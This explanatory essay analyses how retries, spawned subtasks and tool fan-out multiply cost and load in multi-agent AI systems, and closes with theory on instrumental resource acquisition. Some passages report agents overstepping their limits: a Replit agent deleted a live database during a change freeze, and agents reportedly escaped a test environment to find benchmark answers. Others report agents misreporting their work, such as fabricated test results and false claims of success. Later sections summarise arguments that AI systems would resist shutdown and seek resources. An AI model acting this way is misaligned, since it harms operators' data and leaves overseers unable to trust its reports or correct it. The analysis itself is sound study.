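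Switching to another model helps only if it can solve tasks that the first one can't. Iyengar compared Llama-3-8B with Gemma-7B on the 128 maths problems and found that they mostly failed on the same ones. Splitting the attempts between them improved coverage by 1.6 percentage points, compared with the 5 points expected if their failures had been independent. Much stronger systems also fail on the same tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, including 26 that none of 175 submitted agent systems solved and 67 that fewer than 5% of the systems solved.

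An agent that sees why it failed can improve its answer, which raises p, the chance that an attempt is correct. It can also fit its answer more closely to the test, which raises f, the chance that a wrong answer passes. Suppose feedback raises p from 10% to 20% and f from 5% to 20%. The chance that the loop accepts the next answer rises from 14.5% to 36%, so it finishes sooner on average, but the share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 69% to 56%.

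The pass rate alone can't distinguish these two effects, and Ye and colleagues' check against the full test suites suggests that the second can happen. *FC-SWE* recommends separating the verifier that guides retries from the tests that produce the final score. For the test-suite loop, the company could keep some tests hidden from the agents and run them only after the visible ones pass. If the orchestrator sends failures from the hidden tests back to the agents, those tests are no longer hidden, and the company needs new ones for the final check.

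## How do retries and spawned tasks multiply a small fault?

A loop that retries one task replaces each failed attempt with one new attempt, but an orchestrator can also create several tasks after a failure. In the test-suite loop, it might respond to a failed repair by sending one agent to find the cause, one to try a different fix and one to check the surrounding code. If any of those three fails, it creates three more.

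Suppose each task fails with probability q and each failure creates m new tasks. Each task then causes mq new ones on average, and this average is the amplification factor. One task leads to mq tasks in the next generation, (mq)² in the one after that, and so on. If mq is below one, the expected total is

1 + mq + (mq)² + … = 1 / (1 − mq).

Mathematicians call this a branching process. With m = 3, small changes in the failure rate eventually have very large effects:

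| Failure rate q | Amplification factor | Expected total tasks | Chance that the work never ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.32 | 0.96 | 25 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 1 | No limit | 0 |
| 0.40 | 1.20 | No limit | 18% |

At a failure rate of exactly one third, every run eventually stops, but a few last so long that the average run length is infinite. Even at a rate of 0.40, 82% of runs stop on their own, so a few successful trials don't show that a system is safe.

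Individual runs also vary widely around these averages. At q = 0.30, 70% of runs consist of a single successful task, but if the first task fails, the expected total is 31 tasks.

With m = 1, the formula gives the average number of attempts in the simple retry loop described earlier. That loop's amplification factor is q, so the number of active tasks can't grow.

The model assumes that tasks fail independently and at a constant rate. If the orchestrator splits a hard job into smaller ones, each may be easier, and the work dies out sooner. But if all the new tasks need the same missing component, they all fail, and successive generations contain 1, 3, 9 and 27 tasks. The limit of eight simultaneous agents would make the extra tasks wait in a queue, but it wouldn't prevent this growth.

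### Retries inside retries

A call from an agent to an outside service often passes through several layers, such as the agent's harness, the tool's code and the library that contacts the service. Each layer may retry independently. If three layers each allow four attempts, a single request can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 calls. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, describes five layers with three attempts each, which can multiply the load on a failing database by 243.

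These worst cases occur only if every call fails. If calls fail independently with probability q, three layers of four attempts behave like one loop of up to 64 attempts, and the average number of calls is (1 − q⁶⁴)/(1 − q).

| Calls that fail | Average calls with one layer | Average calls with three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2 |
| 90% | 3.4 | 10 |
| 100% | 4 | 64 |

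A team that tests its system with occasional random faults may therefore never notice the nested retries. They show up when a service fails completely, which is when the extra calls do the most harm.

The Amazon Web Services guideline *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* recommends retrying at only one level. Retrying at the top level can repeat work that lower levels have already finished. For an agent, that could mean rerunning a whole session because one search failed. Pan (2026), an engineer who writes about agent systems, recommends at most two or three retries of an operation across all levels combined. If the library already retries three times, neither the agent loop nor anything in between should retry.

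That rule is harder to enforce when a language model is one of the layers. After the library stops retrying, the model may read the error and call the same tool again. Retry settings don't limit these new calls, so the harness has to count them itself.

### When overload outlasts its cause

So far the failure rate has been constant, but when overload causes failures, each retry adds load and makes other calls more likely to fail. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* defines a cascading failure as one that grows over time through positive feedback.

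In a metastable failure, the overload continues even after its cause has gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced a general framework for such failures, using examples from Facebook. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson et al., 2022) illustrates the idea with a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Some background work cuts its capacity to 600. Requests start to time out, the senders retry them, and the load doubles to 1,400. When the background work ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load stays at 1,400.

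A service that can handle 1,000 requests a second may still answer almost none of those 1,400 in time. If it works through a long queue in order, it may reach each request only after the sender has stopped waiting. The senders then keep retrying, even though the service is fully busy.

If each request causes at most one retry, the service can always recover when it receives fewer than 500 new requests a second, because even twice that number is within its capacity. Between 500 and 1,000, it works normally until a large enough shock overloads it. Huang and colleagues call this the vulnerable state and say operators choose it because it is efficient. For example, a database that can handle 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if a cache of recent answers handles 90% of them. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times the load it can handle.

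Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and identified 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, a count that includes one case at Twitter. At least four of the 15 major AWS outages in the previous decade were metastable failures. Retries sustained more than half of the failures studied, and operators reduced the load directly in over 55%. Outages most often lasted between four and ten hours. The reports often left out details, so the researchers had to judge whether some cases fitted the definition. Metastable failures are still rare. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), written partly by employees of a large cloud company, reports that existing safeguards prevent or limit the vast majority of failures in the public cloud.

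### The AWS outage of October 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an overload that continued for three hours after engineers had fixed its cause. DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. At 11:48 PM Pacific time on 19 October, a slow copy of the program that updates DynamoDB's internet addresses overwrote the newest addresses with an older set, and a faster copy then deleted that set because it was out of date. This emptied DynamoDB's address record for one AWS region, so other systems could not make new connections to DynamoDB there.

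The fault spread to EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines. A management program holds a lease on each of EC2's physical servers and renews it by checking the server every few minutes. Those checks needed DynamoDB, so they failed and the leases gradually expired. Virtual machines already running kept working, but EC2 couldn't start new ones on a server without a lease.

Engineers restored DynamoDB's addresses at 2:25 AM, and the database was working again. The management program then tried to renew leases across the whole region, but there were so many that the attempts timed out before they could finish. The program queued more work to try again and could make no progress, a state AWS calls "congestive collapse".

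AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 AM, after trying several other remedies, engineers began limiting incoming work and restarting selected management machines. The restarts emptied the queues, so new attempts could finish in time, and by 5:28 AM every server had a lease.

AWS doesn't give queue lengths or retry counts, so we can't calculate the amplification factor. Still, the case shows why even one retry per failure can cause a lasting overload. If the overload makes nearly every attempt fail, the waiting work never shrinks.

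Because of the backlog of network updates, some new machines entered service before their network connections were ready. Their health checks alternately failed and passed, so AWS's load balancers, which distribute traffic, kept removing and restoring them. This is flapping, as in the earlier routing examples. The changing results also put more load on the health-check system, and its delays triggered the automatic removal of more capacity. Engineers switched off that automatic response at 9:36 AM. AWS planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove and to restrict incoming network updates when the queue is long.

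### Could a shared rate limit couple many agents?

Model providers usually limit how many calls or tokens a customer can use per minute. When a company's agents share one limit, a burst of calls from some of them can cause the provider to reject calls from the rest. Pan describes how even a single agent can reach the limit, hit it again when it retries, and use up its allowance without finishing any work.

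A brief overload can become a lasting one when retries repeat work that was already completed. Rejection alone doesn't necessarily have this effect, because if rejected calls don't count against a limit of 100 calls a minute, the provider can still complete 100. Suppose a company starts eight jobs a minute, each needing ten model calls, so it normally uses 80 calls. A burst from another program causes the provider to reject 20% of calls, and the harness restarts a job from the beginning whenever one of its calls fails. Only 11% of runs then get through all ten calls, and each finished job uses 33 completed calls on average. Eight jobs a minute would need 266, far above the limit, so the overload continues after the burst ends.

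If the harness instead saves its progress and repeats only the rejected call, each job still needs ten completed calls. The company then needs only 80 calls a minute, and the backlog clears. A fixed team of agents would also be safer than a steady stream of new jobs, as long as each agent makes one call at a time and waits before retrying.

Pan explains the mechanism but doesn't report an outage that it caused. The cases Huang and colleagues collected involve ordinary software and predate the current generation of agents. The argument that language-model agents could lock one another out therefore rests on the similarity between the mechanisms, not on a documented case.

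*Retry Budgets for LLM Agents* (Pan) cites a July 2025 entry in the public issue tracker for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, about a session that used 1.67 billion tokens in five hours, with an estimated bill of $16,000 to $50,000. The session continued through 253 usage-limit errors, which was one of four causes listed. This second-hand report covers a single session, so it doesn't tell us whether a shared limit can couple several agents.

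### When successful calls create more work

A research agent can multiply its work even when no call fails. If it looks up a topic and finds three related ones, it may look up all three, and each may lead to three more. Security researchers call this tool fan-out. The amplification factor is the average number of new topics the agent follows after each call, so making the tool more reliable doesn't reduce it.

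In September 2026, the security company Forcepoint simulated a research agent whose source kept returning new topics. According to SC Media, an agent without limits made 500 calls at a simulated cost of $10. An agent with limits on calls and depth, and a circuit breaker that stopped the run when it detected excessive fan-out, made one call for $0.02.

Forcepoint chose the 500-call cap and the price of $0.02 per call for the demonstration, so neither total measures what a real agent would spend. It also used a simulated lookup instead of a live website and said it had not seen this exact scenario in the real world. The comparison shows that limits can stop fan-out, but not how to set them. An agent that stops after one call may cost little because it has barely started its research.

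A depth limit alone gives little protection if the source returns many topics per result. Over three levels, an agent that follows every topic makes 13 calls if each result contains three topics and 10,101 if each contains 100. The harness therefore also needs to limit either the number of topics the agent follows from each result or the total number of calls.

The scenario comes from the 2026 edition of a list of major security risks in language-model applications, published by OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. OWASP calls the general problem unbounded consumption, meaning that an application lacks proper controls on its use of resources, and moved it from tenth place in 2025 to sixth. Invicti, a software-security company, explains that the new entry focuses on attackers who can cause expensive computation at almost no cost to themselves. Limiting the number of requests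 is not enough, because a single request may start a long chain of reasoning or many tool calls.

An attacker could plant a page with an endless supply of topics, or offer a tool that prompts the agent to keep calling it. *A Structural Risk via MCP Tools* (2026) studies malicious tools that cause repeated calls and long reasoning by appearing to encourage thoroughness. Fan-out can also happen without an attacker. TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?*, reporting on Forcepoint's research, notes that a badly configured automation can run up the same kind of bill.

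### Which remedies lower the amplification factor?

| Remedy | What it does | Effect on the amplification factor |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential backoff | Makes each wait longer than the last, often by doubling it | None, unless conditions improve during the wait |
| Jitter | Adds a random amount to each wait | Lowers it if simultaneous calls cause the failures |
| Circuit breaker | Stops calls to a service after too many errors | Reduces it to zero for that service while calls are blocked |
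| Load shedding | Makes an overloaded service reject some work early | Lowers it by letting the accepted work finish in time |
| Retry budget | Limits retries to a share of all calls | Keeps it at or below that share |

Backoff helps when a fault is short, but it may only postpone the load when a fault is long. Suppose a service receives 700 new requests a second, every request fails, and the senders retry after waits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds. After 15 seconds, the service receives 700 new requests and 2,800 retries every second, the same total as without the waits. Many of the later retries succeed if the fault lasts five seconds, but if it lasts an hour, backoff only delays the peak by 15 seconds. Longer waits do reduce the load from a fixed team of agents, because an agent can't start new work while it waits.

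Programmers often cap the wait between retries so that it doesn't grow too long. The Amazon Builders' Library points out that all the clients then keep retrying at the capped rate, so Amazon usually limits the number of retries as well.

Jitter adds randomness to the wait before each retry, so that retries don't all arrive together. For example, a service that can handle 200 calls a second might reject calls from 1,000 agents at once. If they all retry after eight seconds, the service receives 1,000 calls at once and rejects most of them again. If each agent waits a random time of up to eight seconds, the service receives about 125 calls a second and can handle them all. Jitter doesn't help if the average load is already too high.

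A circuit breaker blocks calls altogether, so it can stop a retry storm quickly. The Amazon Builders' Library warns that switching abruptly between normal and blocked operation is hard to test and can make recovery much slower. With agents, a breaker may also shift the load to another tool, since a model that can't reach one search tool may start using a different one.

Load shedding can break the cycle in Huang and colleagues' example. Of the 1,400 requests arriving each second, 700 are new and 700 are retries. If the service immediately rejects 400 of them at random, about 200 of the rejected requests are new ones that the senders will retry. In the next second it receives 700 new requests and 200 retries, which is within its capacity of 1,000. This works only if rejecting a request takes little work. Google's *Handling Overload* notes that rejecting a very simple request can take almost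 as much work as answering it, in which case the sender should hold back some requests itself.

An overloaded service can also do less work per request. For example, Google Search searches a smaller part of its index when overloaded, according to Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services*. The test-suite loop could run only the most relevant tests when its queue is long, but it would then accept more faulty repairs.

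A retry budget limits the amplification factor. A conference talk published by USENIX (2018), an association of computer-systems researchers and engineers, gives the example of capping retries at 10% of outgoing requests. Each call then causes at most 0.1 further calls on average, so the total load can't exceed 1/(1 − 0.1), or about 1.11, times the number of original requests. In Huang and colleagues' example, that limit is 778 requests a second, and the service recovers once its capacity returns to 1,000.

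AWS builds a related limit into the software that customers use to call its services. AWS's *Retry behavior* explains that, by default, each retry uses up part of a quota and successful requests refill it. During a complete outage no requests succeed, so the quota isn't refilled and the software can retry less than it could if the service were healthy.

Pan recommends setting the budget for agents in text tokens, because a retry that resends 50,000 tokens uses far more capacity than one that resends 2,000. He also argues that the agent loop should enforce the budget, since software that only handles network requests has no information about how much history each retry resends.

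The budget also has to cover retries that look like new work. If an agent rewords a failed search, or the orchestrator replaces a failed task with three others, ordinary network software counts these as new requests. Separate budgets for each agent would leave the same gap, because every new agent would start with a full budget. For the test-suite loop, the company could set one budget for the whole repair job, shared by every agent, including those created after a failure.

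## Do AI agents spend more when they keep failing?

A company's bill for AI agents is the number of jobs multiplied by the average number of rounds per job and the average cost per round. Repeated failure could raise the bill by adding rounds or by making each round more expensive. It could also lead an agent to use files or systems outside its original task, which can do great harm while adding almost nothing to the bill. Researchers have measured the number of rounds much more carefully than the cost per round or changes in the scope of a job.

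### Do failing runs last longer?

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on the 500 software faults in SWE-bench Verified. Each model tried to fix every fault four times, for 16,000 runs in total. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are no longer their developers' newest. All eight used the same harness, OpenHands, which sent the full history to the model again in every round.

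On average, the agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code and 3,500 times as many as a coding question that a model answers in one reply. Most of these were input tokens. The problem that took the most tokens took about 7 million more than the one that took the fewest. Even when the same model repeated the same problem, its highest token count was typically about twice its lowest, so a twofold difference between runs is quite normal. The largest gap was thirtyfold.

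Agents used the most tokens on the problems with the lowest success rates. Difficulty can cause both, so this doesn't show that failing makes agents use more tokens. An obscure fault, for example, may require an agent to read more files and also be harder to fix.

Comparing runs of the same problem controls for difficulty. When Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs of a problem by cost, the success rate rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the more expensive runs, agents viewed and edited the same files far more often. But repetition is not a reliable sign of failure, because even on problems that every model solved, about half of the file actions by Kimi-K2 and two other high-cost models repeated an earlier action on the same file.

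Failed runs can also be longer simply because success ends a run. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of solving a problem in each round, and the harness stops it after a success or after ten rounds. Successful runs then last 3.8 rounds on average and failed runs always last ten, even though the agent doesn't change its behavior after a failure.

Bai and colleagues also compared 230 problems that every model solved with 100 that every model failed. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 each used less than 0.5 million more tokens on the failed problems than on the solved ones, while Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more. The researchers suggest that models lack a reliable way to recognise an unsolvable task and stop. The two sets differ in difficulty, but every model faced the same problems in the same harness, so the gap between Kimi-K2 and the GPT models must come from the models. Some of it may just reflect Kimi-K2's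 higher token use overall, including on the problems it solved.

Adjusting for human ratings of difficulty wouldn't settle this question. Experts estimated how long a developer would need for each problem, but the rank correlation between their estimates and the agents' token use was only 0.32, where 1 would mean identical rankings. On about 7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes, agents used more tokens than they did on the average problem rated at over an hour.

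A better experiment would assign failure at random. Researchers could take problems that an agent had just solved, tell it in half the cases that its solution had failed, and measure how much more it spent. The problems in both groups would then be equally difficult on average.

Agents' own forecasts of their token use are little help in spotting an abnormal run. Bai and colleagues had each agent inspect a problem and predict its token use before starting. The correlation between predicted and actual use never exceeded 0.39, and every model tended to underestimate, so a run that exceeds its forecast is not necessarily abnormal. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 also used more than twice as many tokens on the prediction as on the repair.

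### When agents stop too soon

Some failing agents spend less because they give up or falsely report success. In Bai and colleagues' study, the lowest-spending runs did slightly worse than the second lowest, as we would expect if some ended too soon. As described earlier, a minority of Zhao and colleagues' failed runs ended early, and one of Ye and colleagues' agents falsely reported success.

In a better-known case from July 2025, an agent on the programming platform Replit deleted a live database during a ban on changes. According to WitnessAI, a security vendor, the agent then fabricated test results and wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the data. This brief vendor summary is weak evidence about how often agents report false success, but it shows how a false report could hide a failure from a loop that relies on the agent's own reports.

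Suppose a coding agent in the test-suite loop claims to have repaired all 12 failing tests but has repaired none. An orchestrator that accepts the claim ends the job after one round, while one that runs the tests itself finds the 12 failures and starts another round. A better verifier can therefore raise spending even if the agent behaves the same way, and low spending doesn't show that the work succeeded.

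Early stopping also distorts averages. If half of all failed runs stop after one round and the other half continue to a limit of ten, failed runs average 5.5 rounds, more than the 3.8 rounds of the successful runs in the earlier example, even though half of the failed runs were much shorter.

### Does each round get more expensive?

Resending a growing history can make each round more expensive than the last, whether or not the agent is failing. SC Media quotes an OWASP example in which a turn costs about $0.001 at the start of a session and $0.50 by turn 100. If the cost rose evenly, the 100 turns would cost about $25 in total, compared with $0.10 if every turn cost as much as the first.

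The increase is less smooth in practice. Bai and colleagues tracked each round of one repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The cost of rereading the history rose steadily, but the total cost per round went up and down, jumping when the agent opened new files, wrote a script or ran tests. Long test output would add just as much to the history whether the test passed or failed.

A harness can also keep failed attempts from making later ones more expensive by limiting what it carries forward, as the *FC-SWE* harness did.

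In the stricter sense, an orchestrator escalates only when it chooses a larger team or a more expensive model because the last attempt failed. Psychologists have studied a similar tendency in people since the 1970s. They call it escalation of commitment, which means continuing to invest in a failing course of action because of what one has already put into it.

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, adapted a classic experiment on the tendency to spend more after failure for o4-mini, an OpenAI model. The model played a financial executive who put $10 million into one of a company's two divisions. It then saw the results of the next five years and divided another $20 million between the same divisions. In some trials, a predecessor had made the first investment. In others, two copies of the model discussed the decision, either as equals or with one in charge. In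 a separate experiment, the model played a character who had a personal stake in a failing division and $50 million to divide.

| Who decided, after poor results | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One model, after its own first choice | 500 | $4.65 million of $20 million to the failing division |
| One model, after a predecessor's choice | 500 | $5.18 million of $20 million to the failing division |
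| Two models, one in charge | 249 | Escalation in 46.2% of trials |
| Two models as equals | 251 | Escalation in 99.2% of trials |
| One model playing an executive with a personal stake | 2,000 | 69% of $50 million to the failing division |

In the original experiment, people invested most in a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. The single model instead gave a failing division it had chosen less than a quarter of the money, slightly less than when it wasn't responsible for the first choice. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) uses a similar comparison to test for the bias. The model is asked how willing it is to change a questionable decision, and the same decision is presented as either its own or someone else's.

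Barkett and colleagues conclude that a model working alone reasons well about costs and benefits, but one of their results is hard to reconcile with this. When the model only advised an executive, it supported none of the 500 plans to put more money into a failing division. A sensible adviser would be more willing to move money out of a failing division than out of a successful one, but the model supported just 12.6% of plans to move money out of a failing division and 85.8% of plans to move it out of a successful one.

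The results for pairs are striking but need replication. The paper's table gives average shares of 0.462 and 0.992 for one division, which are identical to the two escalation rates. It also gives an overall average of 0.487, but combining the two groups would give 0.728, so at least one of these figures is wrong. The discussion lists the pair experiment among those that showed rational decisions, which contradicts the abstract. The pairs also exchanged three rounds of messages before deciding, while the single models didn't, so longer deliberation might account for some of the difference.

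The prompt for the personal-stake experiment was extreme. The character had supported the failing division for two decades, held stock options tied to it, and was going through a divorce while paying for a child's college. Barkett and colleagues had no comparison group without these pressures, so they can't tell which ones mattered. The options also gave the character a financial reason to favour the division, apart from any attachment to past spending.

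More importantly for a replanning loop, the total budget was fixed in every trial, so the model could move money towards a failing division but couldn't spend more overall. An orchestrator can add agents after each failed round. The experiment, which tested one older model with imaginary money, is therefore weak evidence of what an orchestrator would do. A closer test would let a model choose after every failure whether to stop, repeat the round at the same cost or pay for a larger team.

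### How reliable are the runaway-bill stories?

Public accounts of agent incidents often leave out the details needed to identify a retry rule. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a ledger of 59 cases in which agents took harmful actions that their operators didn't intend. Manifold Security, the vendor that compiled it, found that only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause and 12% named the exact model and version. The incidents involve much more than large bills, but the two best-known stories about runaway spending have the same gaps.

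The better-supported story is about an accounting agent that made more than 15,000 expensive calls to paid services in less than an hour. It ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live business transactions, and no attacker was involved. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) attributes the story to a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy.

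Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, gives more detail, which he also attributes to the Mandiant report. A financial-services company had assigned the agent to resolve discrepancies in its accounts. The agent hit a corrupted null value, a marker for missing data, and the tool that should have formatted the record failed. The agent then kept trying to correct the record. The cause is less certain than the bill, because Help Net Security doesn't mention the null value and Churchill, who runs his own agents, uses the case to argue for spending limits.

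Those figures imply more than four calls a second, at about $3.30 each. A single agent that waited for a language model's reply before each new call could hardly make calls that fast. The loop probably ran many calls in parallel, or some of the charges came from services other than a language model. If one failure led to several new calls, the loop was amplifying its activity as well as repeating it. Neither account includes the cost over time, so we can't tell whether each attempt became more expensive or there were just many attempts.

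The other story is often repeated but unverified. PolicyLayer's *Runaway Tool Loops* describes a market-research system with four agents, in which an "Analyzer" produced content and a "Verifier" kept requesting more analysis. The loop reportedly ran for 11 days in November 2025 and cost $47,000. PolicyLayer, which sells controls for agents' tool calls, found no named company and no conventional investigation of the incident. Several posts tell the story in the first person, but they appear to share one original author, so they don't independently confirm it.

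The numbers are also inconsistent. PolicyLayer repeats weekly costs of $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400 before the shutdown at $47,000, but four weeks can't fit into 11 days. These costs add up to $25,658, which leaves $21,342 unexplained if $47,000 was the total. If $47,000 was the cost of a fifth week, the total was over $72,000. PolicyLayer still considers the $47,000 figure apparently genuine. The mechanism is plausible, since a loop can never finish if its verifier always finds another fault, but the rising weekly costs can't be used as evidence of escalation.

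### Does failure widen the scope of a job?

The evidence that repeated failure leads agents to go beyond their assigned task is weaker still, because incident accounts seldom record whether an agent had been failing beforehand. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* reports that in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, OpenAI's agents left their test environment to look for benchmark solutions. This shows that agents can go beyond their task, but not that repeated failure causes them to.

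The accounting agent isn't an example of escalation because, in Churchill's account, it already had permission to read and change the billing databases and could disrupt transactions without gaining new access. WitnessAI's summary of the Replit case doesn't report a series of failures before the deletion.

To test the claim, researchers would need to record every file, system and permission an agent tried to use before and after each failure. Using more of them after a failure would sometimes be justified. For example, an agent repairing a login test may find that the real fault is in a shared component outside the three files it was assigned. Researchers would need to distinguish this from an agent that starts changing unrelated files after failing to find a fix. They couldn't do so from spending alone, because an action as serious as deleting a database can take a single command and add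 little to the bill.

### High bills without a failing loop

A company can exceed its AI budget even if every agent finishes its jobs normally. Suppose 500 developers each start ten jobs a day at $2 per job. The company spends $10,000 a day, so in a five-day week it spends as much as the accounting agent reportedly spent in an hour. If the developers find the agents useful and each start 30 jobs a day, the bill triples, although the number of rounds per job and the cost of each round stay the same. A limit on retries would save almost nothing, and the company would have to decide whether the extra work was worth the money.

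Theft can cause a sudden rise in spending that looks like a runaway loop, even though no task has failed. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes criminals who use stolen credentials to run AI models at a company's expense, then resell the access. One victim's account received more than 500,000 calls in less than eight hours, costing nearly $1 million. That averages more than 17 calls a second, about four times the accounting agent's minimum rate.

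Token patterns alone may not distinguish an attack from a loop. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (March 2026) recommends an alert for sudden spikes in the ratio of input to output tokens, because these can indicate malicious instructions or an attempt to exhaust a service. But the ratio also rises when an ordinary agent resends a long history. A company would do better to record which person or program started each job, how many rounds it took and what each round cost. Heavy use would then appear as more jobs from known users, theft as calls that no legitimate user had started, and a runaway loop as a few jobs with unusually many rounds or subtasks.

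### Does an unmet goal raise spending by itself?

The same failure can cost a little or a lot, depending on what the loop does next. Suppose the test-suite loop has 12 failing tests that no agent can repair, each agent costs $5 a round, and the orchestrator starts with four agents. The table shows the cost for up to ten rounds.

| Response to failure | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Ask a person after the first round | $20 |
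| Repeat with the same team and a fresh history | $200 |
| Double the team once, to the limit of eight agents | $380 |
| Keep the same team but add $10 a round for a growing history | $650 |
| Double the team after every failure, without a limit | $20,460 |

The unmet goal is the same in every row, so it can't explain the differences. It raises spending only when a failed check leads to another round, a larger team or a longer history. In ordinary software, a rule in the code determines whether that happens, and an engineer can read and change that rule.

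If a harness lets a language model decide when to stop, the model's tendency to keep trying acts as an unwritten retry rule. Bai and colleagues' comparison of GPT-5 with Kimi-K2 suggests that this tendency differs between models in the same harness. A company that switches models could therefore change its spending on impossible tasks without changing its own code. It can check by giving the new model some tasks that can't succeed and measuring how much it spends before it stops.

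## Is escalating spending the same thing as seeking resources?

A bill that rises after every failure can have two different causes. In the test-suite loop without its limit of eight agents, the first round costs $20 at $5 per agent. By the tenth round, the orchestrator is running 40 agents for $200, and the tests still fail.

Escalating spending has two possible explanations, and the invoices would look the same under both. One is a fixed rule in the code that adds four agents after every failed round. The code doesn't predict what the extra agents will achieve, and it would add four more even if no agent could repair the fault. The other is that the orchestrator is a language model that plans, and it requests a larger team because it predicts that this will make the tests more likely to pass. The second case is instrumental resource acquisition, which means gaining resources because a planner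 represents them as useful for reaching its goal.

### Why almost any goal might favour more resources

In 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced AI systems would tend to acquire resources whatever their goals, unless their designers counteracted the tendency. One of his examples is a robot built only to play chess. Even if nobody programs it to value computers or survival, it has a reason to get more computing power, because that would help it find better moves. It also has a reason to resist anyone who tries to switch it off, because it can't win games while it is off.

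The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual form, the instrumental convergence thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* in 2012. The thesis holds that some intermediate aims make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these aims, which include self-preservation, self-improvement, keeping one's goals unchanged and acquiring resources.

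Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model the world as a set of states connected by actions. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy chooses the actions that collect the most reward. A state's power is how well an optimal policy can do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If every reward between 0 and 1 is equally likely, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one random reward. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two others has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random rewards.

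Turner and colleagues prove that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep more options open. Their main argument uses symmetry. Suppose that going left leads to one final outcome, going right leads to a choice of three, and the agent cares only about where it ends up. If we assign four different rewards to the four outcomes in every possible way, the highest reward is on the left in a quarter of the assignments and on the right in three quarters, so going right is optimal three times as often. Shutdown is often like going left, because it leads to only one outcome.

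The proof doesn't require machines to have human instincts, but it does assume an agent that plans perfectly in a world with a finite number of states. Turner and colleagues leave the study of policies learned by real systems to future work. Perfect planning may not be essential. Turner later argued that an agent choosing at random among all sufficiently good plans has the same tendency, because a larger set of outcomes usually offers more plans that are good enough.

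A bigger limitation for replanning loops is that "most" refers to possible reward functions, not to the goals that companies give their agents. The test-suite loop has one goal, and the job ends when every test passes. For that goal, 40 agents are useful only if they make a pass more likely or quicker. The theorem doesn't show whether they do, because that depends on the repair job. The theorem also doesn't cover the fixed rule, which doesn't choose actions for their results.

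### Useful does not mean pursued

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to inferring what an agent will do from what would help it. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An agent with several goals may turn down a resource that would help with one of them.

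Suppose a single test is failing in the test-suite loop, and each agent independently has a 50% chance of repairing it. Two agents succeed 75% of the time, and ten succeed 99.9% of the time. Another agent always raises the chance of success, so a planner whose only goal is to pass the test always has a reason to add one. Now suppose the planner also counts the cost, with each agent charging $5 and a repair worth $100. The fourth agent raises the chance of success by 6.25 percentage points, which is worth $6.25, so the planner adds it. The fifth would add only $3.13 in value, so the planner stops at four.

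This example treats anything that raises the chance of reaching a goal as promoting it. Philosophers disagree about what promoting a goal means, and *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that no frightening conclusion follows from Bostrom's thesis without an account of promotion.

Thorstad mainly argues against a much stronger claim, that many AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about degree. A country may seek power without wanting to destroy all its rivals, since it may also care somewhat about the welfare of people elsewhere. Neither objection rules out a planner that runs up a tenfold bill, and an orchestrator that requests only 40 agents can still be an expensive problem for a company.

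Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests the instrumental convergence thesis by asking what rational agents would choose if their desires were random. He finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve the agents' own desires, and choices that leave more options later. He doesn't find a general bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources.

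Defenders can reply that resources matter mainly because they leave more choices later. An orchestrator with $200 can do everything it could do with $20, and more. But getting the extra $180 may take time or carry a risk, and Gallow's result gives no reason to expect that the extra choices are usually worth that time or risk. The bias against chance that he describes may be more relevant to a replanning loop. Even a planner with a small, finite job has some reason to add spare agents, because they make failure less likely.

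### Can a bounded service seek resources?

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that AI could develop as a collection of services rather than as a single agent with long-term goals. Each service would do a bounded task with bounded resources in a bounded time. Together, the services could do very advanced work without any of them having goals beyond its current task. In the test-suite example, a repair service would receive eight agents and one hour. Its task would be to return either a repair or a report that it had failed, and wouldn't include getting a ninth agent.

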